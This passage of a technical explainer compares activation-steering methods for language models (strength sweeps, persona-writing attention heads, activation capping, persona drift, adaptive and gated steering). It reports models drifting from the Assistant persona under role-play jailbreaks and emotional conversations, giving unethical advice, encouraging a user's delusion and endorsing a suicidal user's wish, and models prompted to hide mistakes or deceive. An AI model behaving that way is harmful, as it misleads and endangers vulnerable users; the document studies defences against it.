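Like Yang and colleagues, Louapre ranked the strengths by the harmonic mean of the three scores, which has to be computed for each answer separately. On 400 new prompts, α = 8.5 averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The answers' harmonic means averaged only 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a plain instruction in the system prompt. Taking the harmonic mean of the three averages instead would give about 1.0 and hide how many answers failed on at least one score. An answer's harmonic mean is zero if any of its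 scores is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so at least 56% of the answers must have scored zero on something.

Sampling settings also affect the result. Fluency improved when Louapre made sampling less random and penalised tokens that had already appeared, so the sweep should use the same settings as the final use.

The strengths selected in these studies range from about 0.25 to a little over 0.5 of the activation length, so 0.05 to 0.6 is a sensible first range for a sweep. Strengths in that range are not guaranteed to be safe, because the studies used different kinds of vectors, and Wei and colleagues steered only the newest token at each step.

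### A selection worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder wants a pirate persona and has 50 questions for tuning. Without steering, the model scores 2 for the trait and 96 for coherence. With a pirate prompt, it scores 88 and 86. The builder will accept coherence up to five points below the prompt's score, so the minimum is 81.

| Relative strength | Layer 12: trait | Layer 12: coherence | Layer 16: trait | Layer 16: coherence |
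|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 95 | 9 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 93 | 31 | 92 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 89 | 62 | 87 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 82 | 78 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 70 | 84 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 49 | 48 | 80 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

At strength 0.8, the model answers every question with the same string of "arr", so the largest usable strength is between 0.6 and 0.8. The budget rules out 0.5 and 0.6. Of the remaining settings, layer 16 at 0.4 has the highest trait score. Raising the strength to 0.5 would add only 6 points of persona and lower coherence by 11.

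The coherence score of 82 is close to the limit. If single answers vary by about 20 points, an average over 50 answers is typically off by 2.8 points. Picking the best of many noisy scores also tends to favour settings that scored well by chance. The builder therefore tries 0.35 at layer 16, which gives a trait score of 71 and a coherence score of 85, and chooses it for the extra margin.

Louapre gives a formula for the smallest difference between two settings that is unlikely to be chance. For 50 answers per setting, it is 0.39 times the typical variation between answers, or about 8 points here. Layer 16's lead of 37 trait points over layer 12 at 0.4 is well above that threshold. The 3-point gain in coherence from 0.4 to 0.35 is below it and could be chance, although the gain is more believable because coherence declines steadily down the column.

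On 200 unseen questions, the setting scores 69 and 84, and the builder accepts it. If coherence had been 78, the builder would have needed a weaker push and another set of unseen questions, because the first set would have influenced the choice.

### Confirming the choice

Kelkar and colleagues also chose α on half of their questions and tested it on the other half, keeping the two versions of each question in the same half. But they repeated the random split several times and used the most frequently chosen α for all the tests. As a result, they had also used 12 to 15% of the test questions in each split to choose α in another split. Setting aside one test set at the start would avoid this overlap.

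They also set no requirement for output quality when choosing α. For each vector, they took the α whose effect in the expected direction differed most from the average effect of ten random vectors of the same length. For the pacifist vector, they chose α = 500 on Qwen, a strength at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth".

The sycophancy measure makes such a collapse easy to miss. The model chooses between two answers, one of which matches the user's opinion. If it no longer understands the question, it picks each about half the time. Unsteered Qwen chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, so a drop to 50% would look like very effective steering.

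The random vectors are a control worth copying. On Gemma they hardly affected sycophancy, so the much larger effects of the skeptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors must come mainly from their directions. On Qwen the random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied widely from vector to vector. The three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better than the random vectors' average, so part of the improvement on Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. This matters more for a trait defined by doing less of something than for a pirate persona, which a random push is unlikely to produce.

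The sweep should also include negative strengths. Using vectors for a scientist and a contrarian, Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering toward the role, but in Qwen only by steering away from it.

### Finding the heads that write the persona

All these searches add the vector to the whole residual stream, which Izawa and colleagues suspected is a cause of incoherence. The stream also carries information about facts, times and places, so a vector taken from it may include differences unrelated to the persona, and steering amplifies those too. The researchers looked for the parts of the model that add the persona to the stream so they could steer only those.

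The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, which read from other tokens independently. The layer adds up their results:

attention(h) = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + o₃W₃ + …

Here oᵢ is the list of numbers that head i computes, and Wᵢ is a table of learned weights that converts that list to the length of the residual stream.

The team first computed a persona vector at the input and output of every attention step and every MLP. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector's direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention step of layer 20, and then stayed about the same to the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, the turn came at layer 14. To check that the turn was related to personas, they looked at the average activations for 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama's showed no turn at layer 14, and Qwen's showed only a weaker pattern.

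They then steered the output of each attention step and each MLP separately, at α = 2.5, with prompts that called for the opposite of the persona. Trait scores rose substantially only at the attention steps they had already identified, except for Qwen's hallucinating persona, for which layer 19 worked best.

To compare the heads within a layer, they gave each one a contribution score. Write f(x) for the persona vector computed from x in the usual way. The score of head i is

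sᵢ = f(oᵢ)Wᵢ · f(attention)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The score is high when a head contributes a lot in the same direction as the layer's attention as a whole.

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (2, 3) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 3). Their scores are 12, 17 and −4, so the third head partly cancels the other two. The scores always add up to the squared length of the total, here 25, so each score measures a head's share of the persona vector.

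Three heads stood out in each model: 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. They were the same for every persona except Qwen's hallucinating one, for which the team used heads 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19. The team named them Style Modulation Heads. The paper's lists for Llama include both 0 and 32, but the model has only 32 heads per layer, so anyone reusing these heads would need to check how the code numbers them.

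Ranking the heads by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, gave the same top three. Steering any one of them at α = 7.5 raised the trait score, although the most effective head depended on the persona.

### Switching the heads off

The team next ran an ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what it does. They prompted Qwen to adopt the persona and set the output of its high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layers 15 and 19. The trait score dropped sharply. It hardly changed when they disabled high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect, or when they disabled heads at random.

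Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, and the IFEval score did not fall when the team disabled the heads in layer 20. These heads therefore seem to matter for playing a persona but not for recalling facts or writing clearly. The drop in the trait score came from disabling heads in three layers, so the ablation doesn't show that three heads are responsible on their own.

### Five sites compared

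Izawa and colleagues then compared five places to add the vector. They tested each place by amplifying a persona against an opposing prompt and by suppressing a persona that the prompt asked for. With six personas, these two tests made 12 conditions per model.

They scored each site by how strong a persona it allowed at a coherence of 80 or more. For every coherence level from 80 up to the highest that all the sites could reach, they took the best trait score at that level or above, and averaged these scores. In the invented pirate table, layer 16 would score 43 and layer 12 would score 20. Layer 16 scores well below the 78 available at its best setting because the average also includes scores at higher minimum coherence levels.

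These are the results for amplifying three of the personas.

| Where the vector was added | Qwen, humorous | Llama, "loser" | Llama, hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Three heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

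Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of the 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of the 12 on Llama. In the other three Llama conditions, which amplified the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, steering the residual stream just after attention scored best and steering the three heads came second. Including the opposing heads, those with negative scores, usually made the results worse, although the team had hoped it would keep the text coherent.

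The team also calculated a more pessimistic version of the score. By that measure, the three heads did best in 10 of the 12 conditions on Llama, and the hallucinating persona was the only exception under both versions. The heads also did best in every suppression test on both models. But no site scored above 6.1 for amplifying evil, so choosing a better site may not help with a persona that the model can hardly express coherently.

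For these two models, the choice of site is really a choice of vector. A layer adds its attention output to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output has the same effect as adding it to the stream just afterwards. The same is true of the heads, since adding αf(oᵢ) to one head's output adds αf(oᵢ)Wᵢ to the stream. All the sites except the one after the MLP therefore amount to adding different vectors at the same point. A builder can compute the vector for Qwen's three heads once,

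v = f(o₃)W₃ + f(o₅)W₅ + f(o₂₈)W₂₈

and add it after attention in layer 20 with ordinary steering code. Its length will differ from that of the usual vector, so the same α will be a different push. The team tried strengths up to 14 for the heads but only 10 for the other sites, because trait scores rose more slowly with the heads.

The comparison may have put the usual site, the residual stream, at a disadvantage. The paper lists one layer per persona for the comparison, chosen because steering the attention output worked well there. For Llama this is layer 14, but the team's earlier tests on the residual stream used layer 16, which Chen and colleagues had recommended. If all five sites used layer 14, searching separately for the best residual-stream layer might have narrowed the gap.

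The effect on other abilities also depended on the persona. Steering the heads lowered MMLU and IFEval scores the least when the team suppressed a persona or amplified a humorous, passionate or helpless one. When they amplified evil, sycophancy or hallucination, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered scores less. They take this to mean that harmful behaviour involves more than style and partly relies on the same components as factual reasoning and following instructions.

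### Larger models are less tidy

The team also looked for these heads in Gemma 3 12B and in Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. In both models, the heads that strongly affect personas are spread over several layers. In Gemma, steering the attention output substantially raised trait scores at six layers between 18 and 28. The persona vector changed direction sharply more than once, so the rule of looking for a single turn doesn't work there.

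In Qwen3 30B, the effective layers were 27, 32 and 39, and the best one varied by trait. Steering heads 10 and 22 raised trait scores, but the contribution score did not fully predict which heads would work. A builder would have to test the candidate heads by steering them, which makes the method somewhat less appealing.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread an ability over more layers. Their two examples can't show that size is the cause, because both models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture. Gemma 3 normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream, so the shortcut of adding a combined head vector afterwards wouldn't be exact.

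Larger models may also need the method less. In Gemma 3 12B, coherence did not fall even when steering a whole attention output pushed the trait score to its maximum. The five-site comparison covers only the two smaller models, so for a larger model the head vector is one more candidate to include in the sweep.

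## Limiting the push while the model runs

A sweep produces one strength, which the program applies to every token of every answer, although some tokens need a larger push than others. Suppose activations in a pirate's answers normally have projections between 5 and 9 on a pirate direction. If steering adds 3, a token that starts at 2 reaches 5, which is inside the range. A token that starts at 7, perhaps because the model has just written "ahoy", reaches 10, which is outside it. No single strength puts both tokens in range, because the first needs a push of at least 3 and the second needs a push of at most 2.

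The alternative is to measure each activation before changing it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do this, and they differ mainly in what they measure and where they stop pushing.

### A floor under the projection

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, changes an activation only when its projection is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is a vector of length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it. With τ = 5 and a projection of 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. With a projection of 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Either way, the part of h at right angles to v stays the same. If v were an axis of length 2 that hadn't been rescaled, the formula would raise ⟨h, v⟩ from 2 to 14 instead of to 5.

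Despite the name, this formula sets a minimum. Replacing min with max would set a maximum. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis as v, so their cap stops the model from moving too far from its default persona.

Capping had a useful effect only when it was applied to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so the layers after a single cap can move the activation below the threshold again.

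### Which end the percentile counts from

To choose τ, the team collected the projections of 912,000 answers for each model, some from the default Assistant and the rest from the role and trait prompts. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities.

The paper almost certainly counts percentiles down from the Assistant end, so only a quarter of the answers lie above τ, its 25th percentile. Most software would call this the 75th percentile, and anyone who used the ordinary 25th would get a much lower floor that rarely did anything. The average Assistant answer lies at about the paper's 25th percentile, and the Assistant has a higher projection than almost every role, which fits only if the count starts from the top. The paper also calls the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the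 25th, which is true only if the 1st percentile is the higher floor. Lu and colleagues' published code describes capping as keeping activations from exceeding a threshold, which would explain the counting if the code uses the axis in reverse.

Anthropic calls capping a "light-touch" intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched. But with the floor near the average Assistant answer, roughly half of the Assistant's own activations should be below it, and the cap raises those too, even in ordinary conversations. Most of these changes are probably small.

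### Fewer harmful answers, with abilities intact

Lu and colleagues tested the cap on the same harmful role-play prompts they had used for steering toward the Assistant. The paper reports that harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Both figures are relative, so if 80% of the answers were harmful without the cap, a 60% reduction would still leave 32%. The same requests rarely produced harmful answers without a persona, so the cap removes much of these prompts' effect, but far from all of it.

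The team checked for damage to the model's abilities with four tests: IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). The chosen settings did not lower performance overall, and some settings improved it slightly.

This evidence is good but a little optimistic. The team compared settings by adding up the changes on the four tests, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. They also report results on the same tests they used to choose the settings. None of the four measures the coherence of free text, which Izawa and colleagues found suffers first under ordinary steering. Switching to a faster software library also lowered the scores by 2 to 3%, so capped and uncapped runs need to use the same library.

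### How conversations pull a model away

A jailbreak prompt moves the model away from the Assistant in one message, whereas in persona drift the model leaves its default persona during a conversation in which nobody has asked it to. To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play human users. In each of four areas, each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each model under study.

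When helping with coding and writing, the models mostly stayed in the Assistant's range, though Gemma drifted somewhat in writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Llama drifted most in the philosophical discussions.

The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. The model stays away if the conversation keeps returning to such subjects, but a practical question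 can bring it back.

Distance from the Assistant also roughly predicted harmful answers. In the test, Qwen took on one of 275 roles in the first turn and received a harmful request in the second. The correlation between the first turn's projection onto this axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A cap on the axis therefore also restrains some harmless characters.

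Coding conversations may not stay stable beyond 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding-agent sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, did not reliably reset the persona. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the Assistant's manner in all the models. This needs no access to activations, so it is worth trying before a cap.

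### The same conversations with a cap

Lu and colleagues replayed four conversations with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. In one, the user had told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Without the cap, Qwen gave unethical advice until a series of practical questions moved it back toward the Assistant. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the samples. With the cap, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

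In another conversation, the user came to believe they were awakening a conscious AI and said their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

The other two conversations involved users in emotional distress. Without the cap, Qwen promised one user exclusive companionship, and Llama endorsed the other's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, both models remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the user's suicidal statements as signs of serious distress.

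These are four selected conversations with simulated users, and a real user would have replied differently to the more cautious answers. The team also used them to check the settings it reports, so they are not an independent test. Still, they show that the cap can change what the model says without making its tone cold or leaving it unable to continue.

It may be enough to cap only the tokens that the model writes. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers did this while replaying a conversation from the study with Qwen, and the model's answers stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. The projections of the user's tokens were nearly the same with and without the cap, which suggests that the axis describes the user, not the model's persona, during the user's turns. A program that monitors drift should therefore average over only the model's tokens.

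It is less clear whether a cap can restrain a model fine-tuned to behave badly. A Manifund funding proposal, *Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, reports preliminary tests in which the published Qwen settings did not reliably remove the bad behaviour. The applicants are not confident in this result, partly because the axis and thresholds came from the original model.

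### Keeping the push within the normal spread

A floor prevents an activation from falling too low, but steering toward a new behaviour can also push it too far. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength for each token according to how widely activations normally vary when the model shows the target behaviour.

The method first sorts prompts into those where the model already shows the behaviour and those where it doesn't. It records the activation at the last token of each prompt, and the steering vector v is the difference between the two groups' averages. For each new activation h, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the group that shows the behaviour. This measures distance in each direction in units of the group's spread, so a step of 6 counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as 1 where it is 6. The limit is the distance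 that 95% of the group stay within. The method solves a quadratic equation for the largest multiplier α that keeps h + αv inside this limit.

Suppose the group is centred at (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the steering direction and 3 across it, and the limit is a distance of 2. With v = (1, 0), the method gives these pushes.

| Starting activation | α | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 10 | (14, 0), on the edge |
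| (4, 3) | 9.5 | (13.5, 3), on the edge |
| (4, 6) | 6 | (10, 6), on the edge |
| (4, 9) | 6 | (10, 9), outside |
| (16, 0) | −2 | (14, 0), on the edge |

An activation that is already unusual in another direction gets a weaker push. If no push can reach the region, as with (4, 9), the method uses the push that gets closest. If the activation has gone too far, a negative α moves it back.

The method always applies the strongest push allowed, which moves the tokens' activations to the far edge of the region. Only about 5% of the group's own activations lie at least that far out. Each steered activation may be plausible by itself, but a whole answer made of them is unusual.

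The limit also ignores much of the activation. Distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so Vogels and colleagues measure them only along the main directions of variation, using enough directions to cover 40% of the variance. An activation can be well inside the limit and still be abnormal in the other directions. The researchers steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups of prompts well enough.

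They tested the method on six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their results for open-ended answers, averaged over the six models. A score of 0.5 means steering produced the behaviour in half of the answers that had lacked it. A negative score means steering removed the behaviour from answers that had shown it. "Myopic reward" is a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later.

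| Method | Refusal | Hallucination | Myopic reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 4.7 |
| MERA | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 7.7 |
| Fixed, α = 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 4.6 |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering produced much more of the target behaviour than a fixed strength did, with only slightly higher perplexity. But the fixed push may have been too weak. On Gemma 2 2B, the average strength over all layers and tokens was 0.08 for the fixed method at α = 1 and between 0.12 and 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering. The averages were closest for refusal, where the methods also performed about equally well. Testing the fixed method at α = 3 or 4 would have shown how much of the advantage comes from adapting the push rather than from pushing harder.

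Staying within the limit does not guarantee good answers either. In a separate test on exam questions, Vogels and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B toward answering correctly, and the method turned about half of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

Capping stops each activation at a threshold, but the results for MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), an earlier adaptive method, suggest that this is safe only if the threshold is well calibrated. In the version that Vogels and colleagues tested, MERA's formula is the same as capping when the vector has length 1, with MERA's threshold in place of τ. Yet on refusal its average perplexity was 14.5, compared with 5.1 for a fixed α of 1, and one of Gemma's answers degenerated into repeating "here". Vogels and colleagues had calibrated the threshold on a set of spam messages and then used it for every behaviour, whereas Lu and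 colleagues measured theirs along the axis they capped.

### A boundary between tokens to push and tokens to leave

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) decide whether to push a token separately from where it should end up. They train a classifier to distinguish the activations of, for example, honest and dishonest answers. The classifier gives them a steering direction and a boundary m, the projection at which both labels are equally likely. Their methods change only tokens whose projection ρ is below m.

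Steer-to-Target-Projection moves every such token to the same projection:

new ρ = μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the projections for honest answers. If the target were equal to m, this would be activation capping.

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves each token by an amount that depends on its distance from the boundary:

new ρ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

At α = 1, this reflects the token across the boundary, so a token 3 units below ends up 3 units above.

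The next table compares the methods on invented projections. The boundary and the cap are both 5, the target is 10, and the mirror method uses α = 1.5.

| Starting projection | Fixed push of 6 | Cap | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 10.9 | 5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 5.1 | 11.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The target method treats a token at 4.9 very differently from one at 5.1, although the two are nearly identical. The mirror method avoids this jump, but it sets no upper limit on the push for tokens that start far below the boundary.

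Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive toward people in distress, then steered it toward honesty or compassion. With these prompts and no steering, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty and 25 for compassion. With prompts that asked for good behaviour, it scored 93 and 81. The table shows each method at its best setting that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. Without steering, the model scored 82.2 on the MMLU exam.

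| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

The adaptive methods did not strengthen the trait much, if at all. Their advantage is in what they preserve, but that comparison is imperfect because the mirror method, which kept the most knowledge, produced the least honesty. On a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, the fixed coefficient gave the most honest answers (80, against 66 and 54) with equally good coherence.

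The target method lost 16 points on MMLU because its classifier had learned only from honest and dishonest answers, which did not establish where neutral text would fall relative to the boundary. Ordinary exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, but on Llama their tokens tended to fall near or below the boundary, so the method pushed them too.

Both methods leave many tokens unchanged, but at their best settings they push the rest harder than their names suggest. For honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer. The team calculated the standard deviation from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far from typical. The mirror method used α = 4, which moves a token from 1 unit below the boundary to 7 units above it.

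The benefit was clearest in longer conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, the fixed coefficient made the model's answers less coherent and more repetitive. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, but stayed stable with the mirror method. Earlier compassionate answers add to the push in later turns, so a strength that was right at the start may become too strong.

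Steering only the tokens the model wrote was much less effective than also steering the prompt. Honesty fell from 75 to 38 with the fixed coefficient and from 77 to 42 with the target method. Steering the prompt probably weakens the harmful instruction before the model begins to answer. The extra computation did not measurably affect speed when the model answered one request at a time.

The same honesty vector also worked on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with the mirror method. Another copy of Llama, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering cut this to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method, so a direction from the original model can still partly work after fine-tuning.

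In the deception game *Among Us*, steering the impostors toward honesty with the target method raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%, but this result is harder to interpret. Herbster and colleagues attribute it to honesty because they see no measurable loss of ability. However, the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have lost because they played badly.

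*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) borrows another kind of correction from engineering. It treats common steering methods as controllers that respond only to the current error, which can leave a lasting gap between the activation and its target. The paper adds one term for the accumulated error, to close that gap, and another for how fast the error is changing, to keep the activation from overshooting.

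### A gate for each token

The target method pushed exam questions because it had no examples of text it should ignore. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, provide such examples. They use 32 sentences that show the unwanted behaviour (the source set), 32 that show the wanted one (the target set) and 32 neutral ones (the control set). The source and target sets determine the push. A separate classifier, trained on the source and control sets, produces a gate g between 0 and 1 for each token:

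steered h = (1 − g) × h + g × T(h)

Here T is any existing steering method. For ordinary addition, T(h) = h + λv, and the equation simplifies to h + gλv. With λ = 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets 1.8v and one with g = 0.05 gets 0.1v.

The gate controls when to steer and is separate from the steering method. The direction that identifies a toxic sentence can therefore differ from the one that makes it polite, and a builder can change the steering method without changing the gate.

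The team tested how well the gate reduces toxic text. The table shows the percentage of toxicity at the best setting that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowered the MMLU score by no more than 3%. The LinEAS method learns its changes at all layers together.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Added vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
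| Added vector with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The gate helped in every case because it steered ordinary text only a little, which allowed a stronger push on toxic text. Comparing the methods under the same limit on damage is fairer than comparing them at a single fixed strength. MERA stayed within that limit here and did about as well as an added vector, which supports the view that its earlier collapse came from poor calibration.

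In one experiment, the gate kept the damage away from unrelated text but didn't reduce it where steering was active. The researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas. Asked to continue a story about an old man in a forest, the model wrote about computer code when the vector was ungated and continued the story when it was gated. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file" and went on about positive numbers.

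The gate also depends on how well its classifier separates source sentences from control sentences. If they are hard to separate, the gate stays near 0.5 for every token, and the method becomes ordinary steering at half strength. The gate adds little for a persona that should appear in every answer. It would be more useful for one that should appear only sometimes, such as a persona that jokes in small talk but not when someone asks about medication.

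### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it needs | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | A vector and a sweep | The size of the push | Where the activation lands |
| Activation capping | A direction and a threshold for it | How low the projection can fall | High projections and all other directions |
| In-Distribution Steering | Prompts with and without the behaviour | Distance from the target group, if the push can reach it | Directions outside the main ones, and answers made mostly of extreme activations |
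| Steer-to-Target-Projection | A classifier boundary and the target's average and spread | Which tokens move, and where they land | How extreme the target is |
| Steer-to-Mirror-Projection | A classifier boundary | Which tokens move, with small corrections near the boundary | Corrections to tokens far below it |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | A third set of neutral examples | How much of the push each token gets | The strength where the gate is open |

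Capping is the obvious choice for a builder who wants to keep the default Assistant, because it holds the model in a region where it has already produced plenty of answers. It doesn't help someone who wants a pirate, because the cap on the Assistant Axis would pull the pirate back toward the Assistant. The new character has to come from a prompt or a steering vector, since the capping formula doesn't supply one.

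A cap could still protect the new persona if it acted along a different direction. For example, a builder could measure the pirate's projections while a prompt keeps the model in character, then set a floor that stops it from slipping out of character. None of these studies tried this with a character. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a related method to protect the quality of the text. It steers a model and also sets a minimum cosine similarity between the model's activations and a direction for coherent English. When an activation falls below the minimum, the cap pulls it back. The paper sets this floor by comparing activations while the model describes a concept in clear English with activations while it acts the concept out. Such a floor could be hard to set for a persona, because the builder wants the model to act the part.
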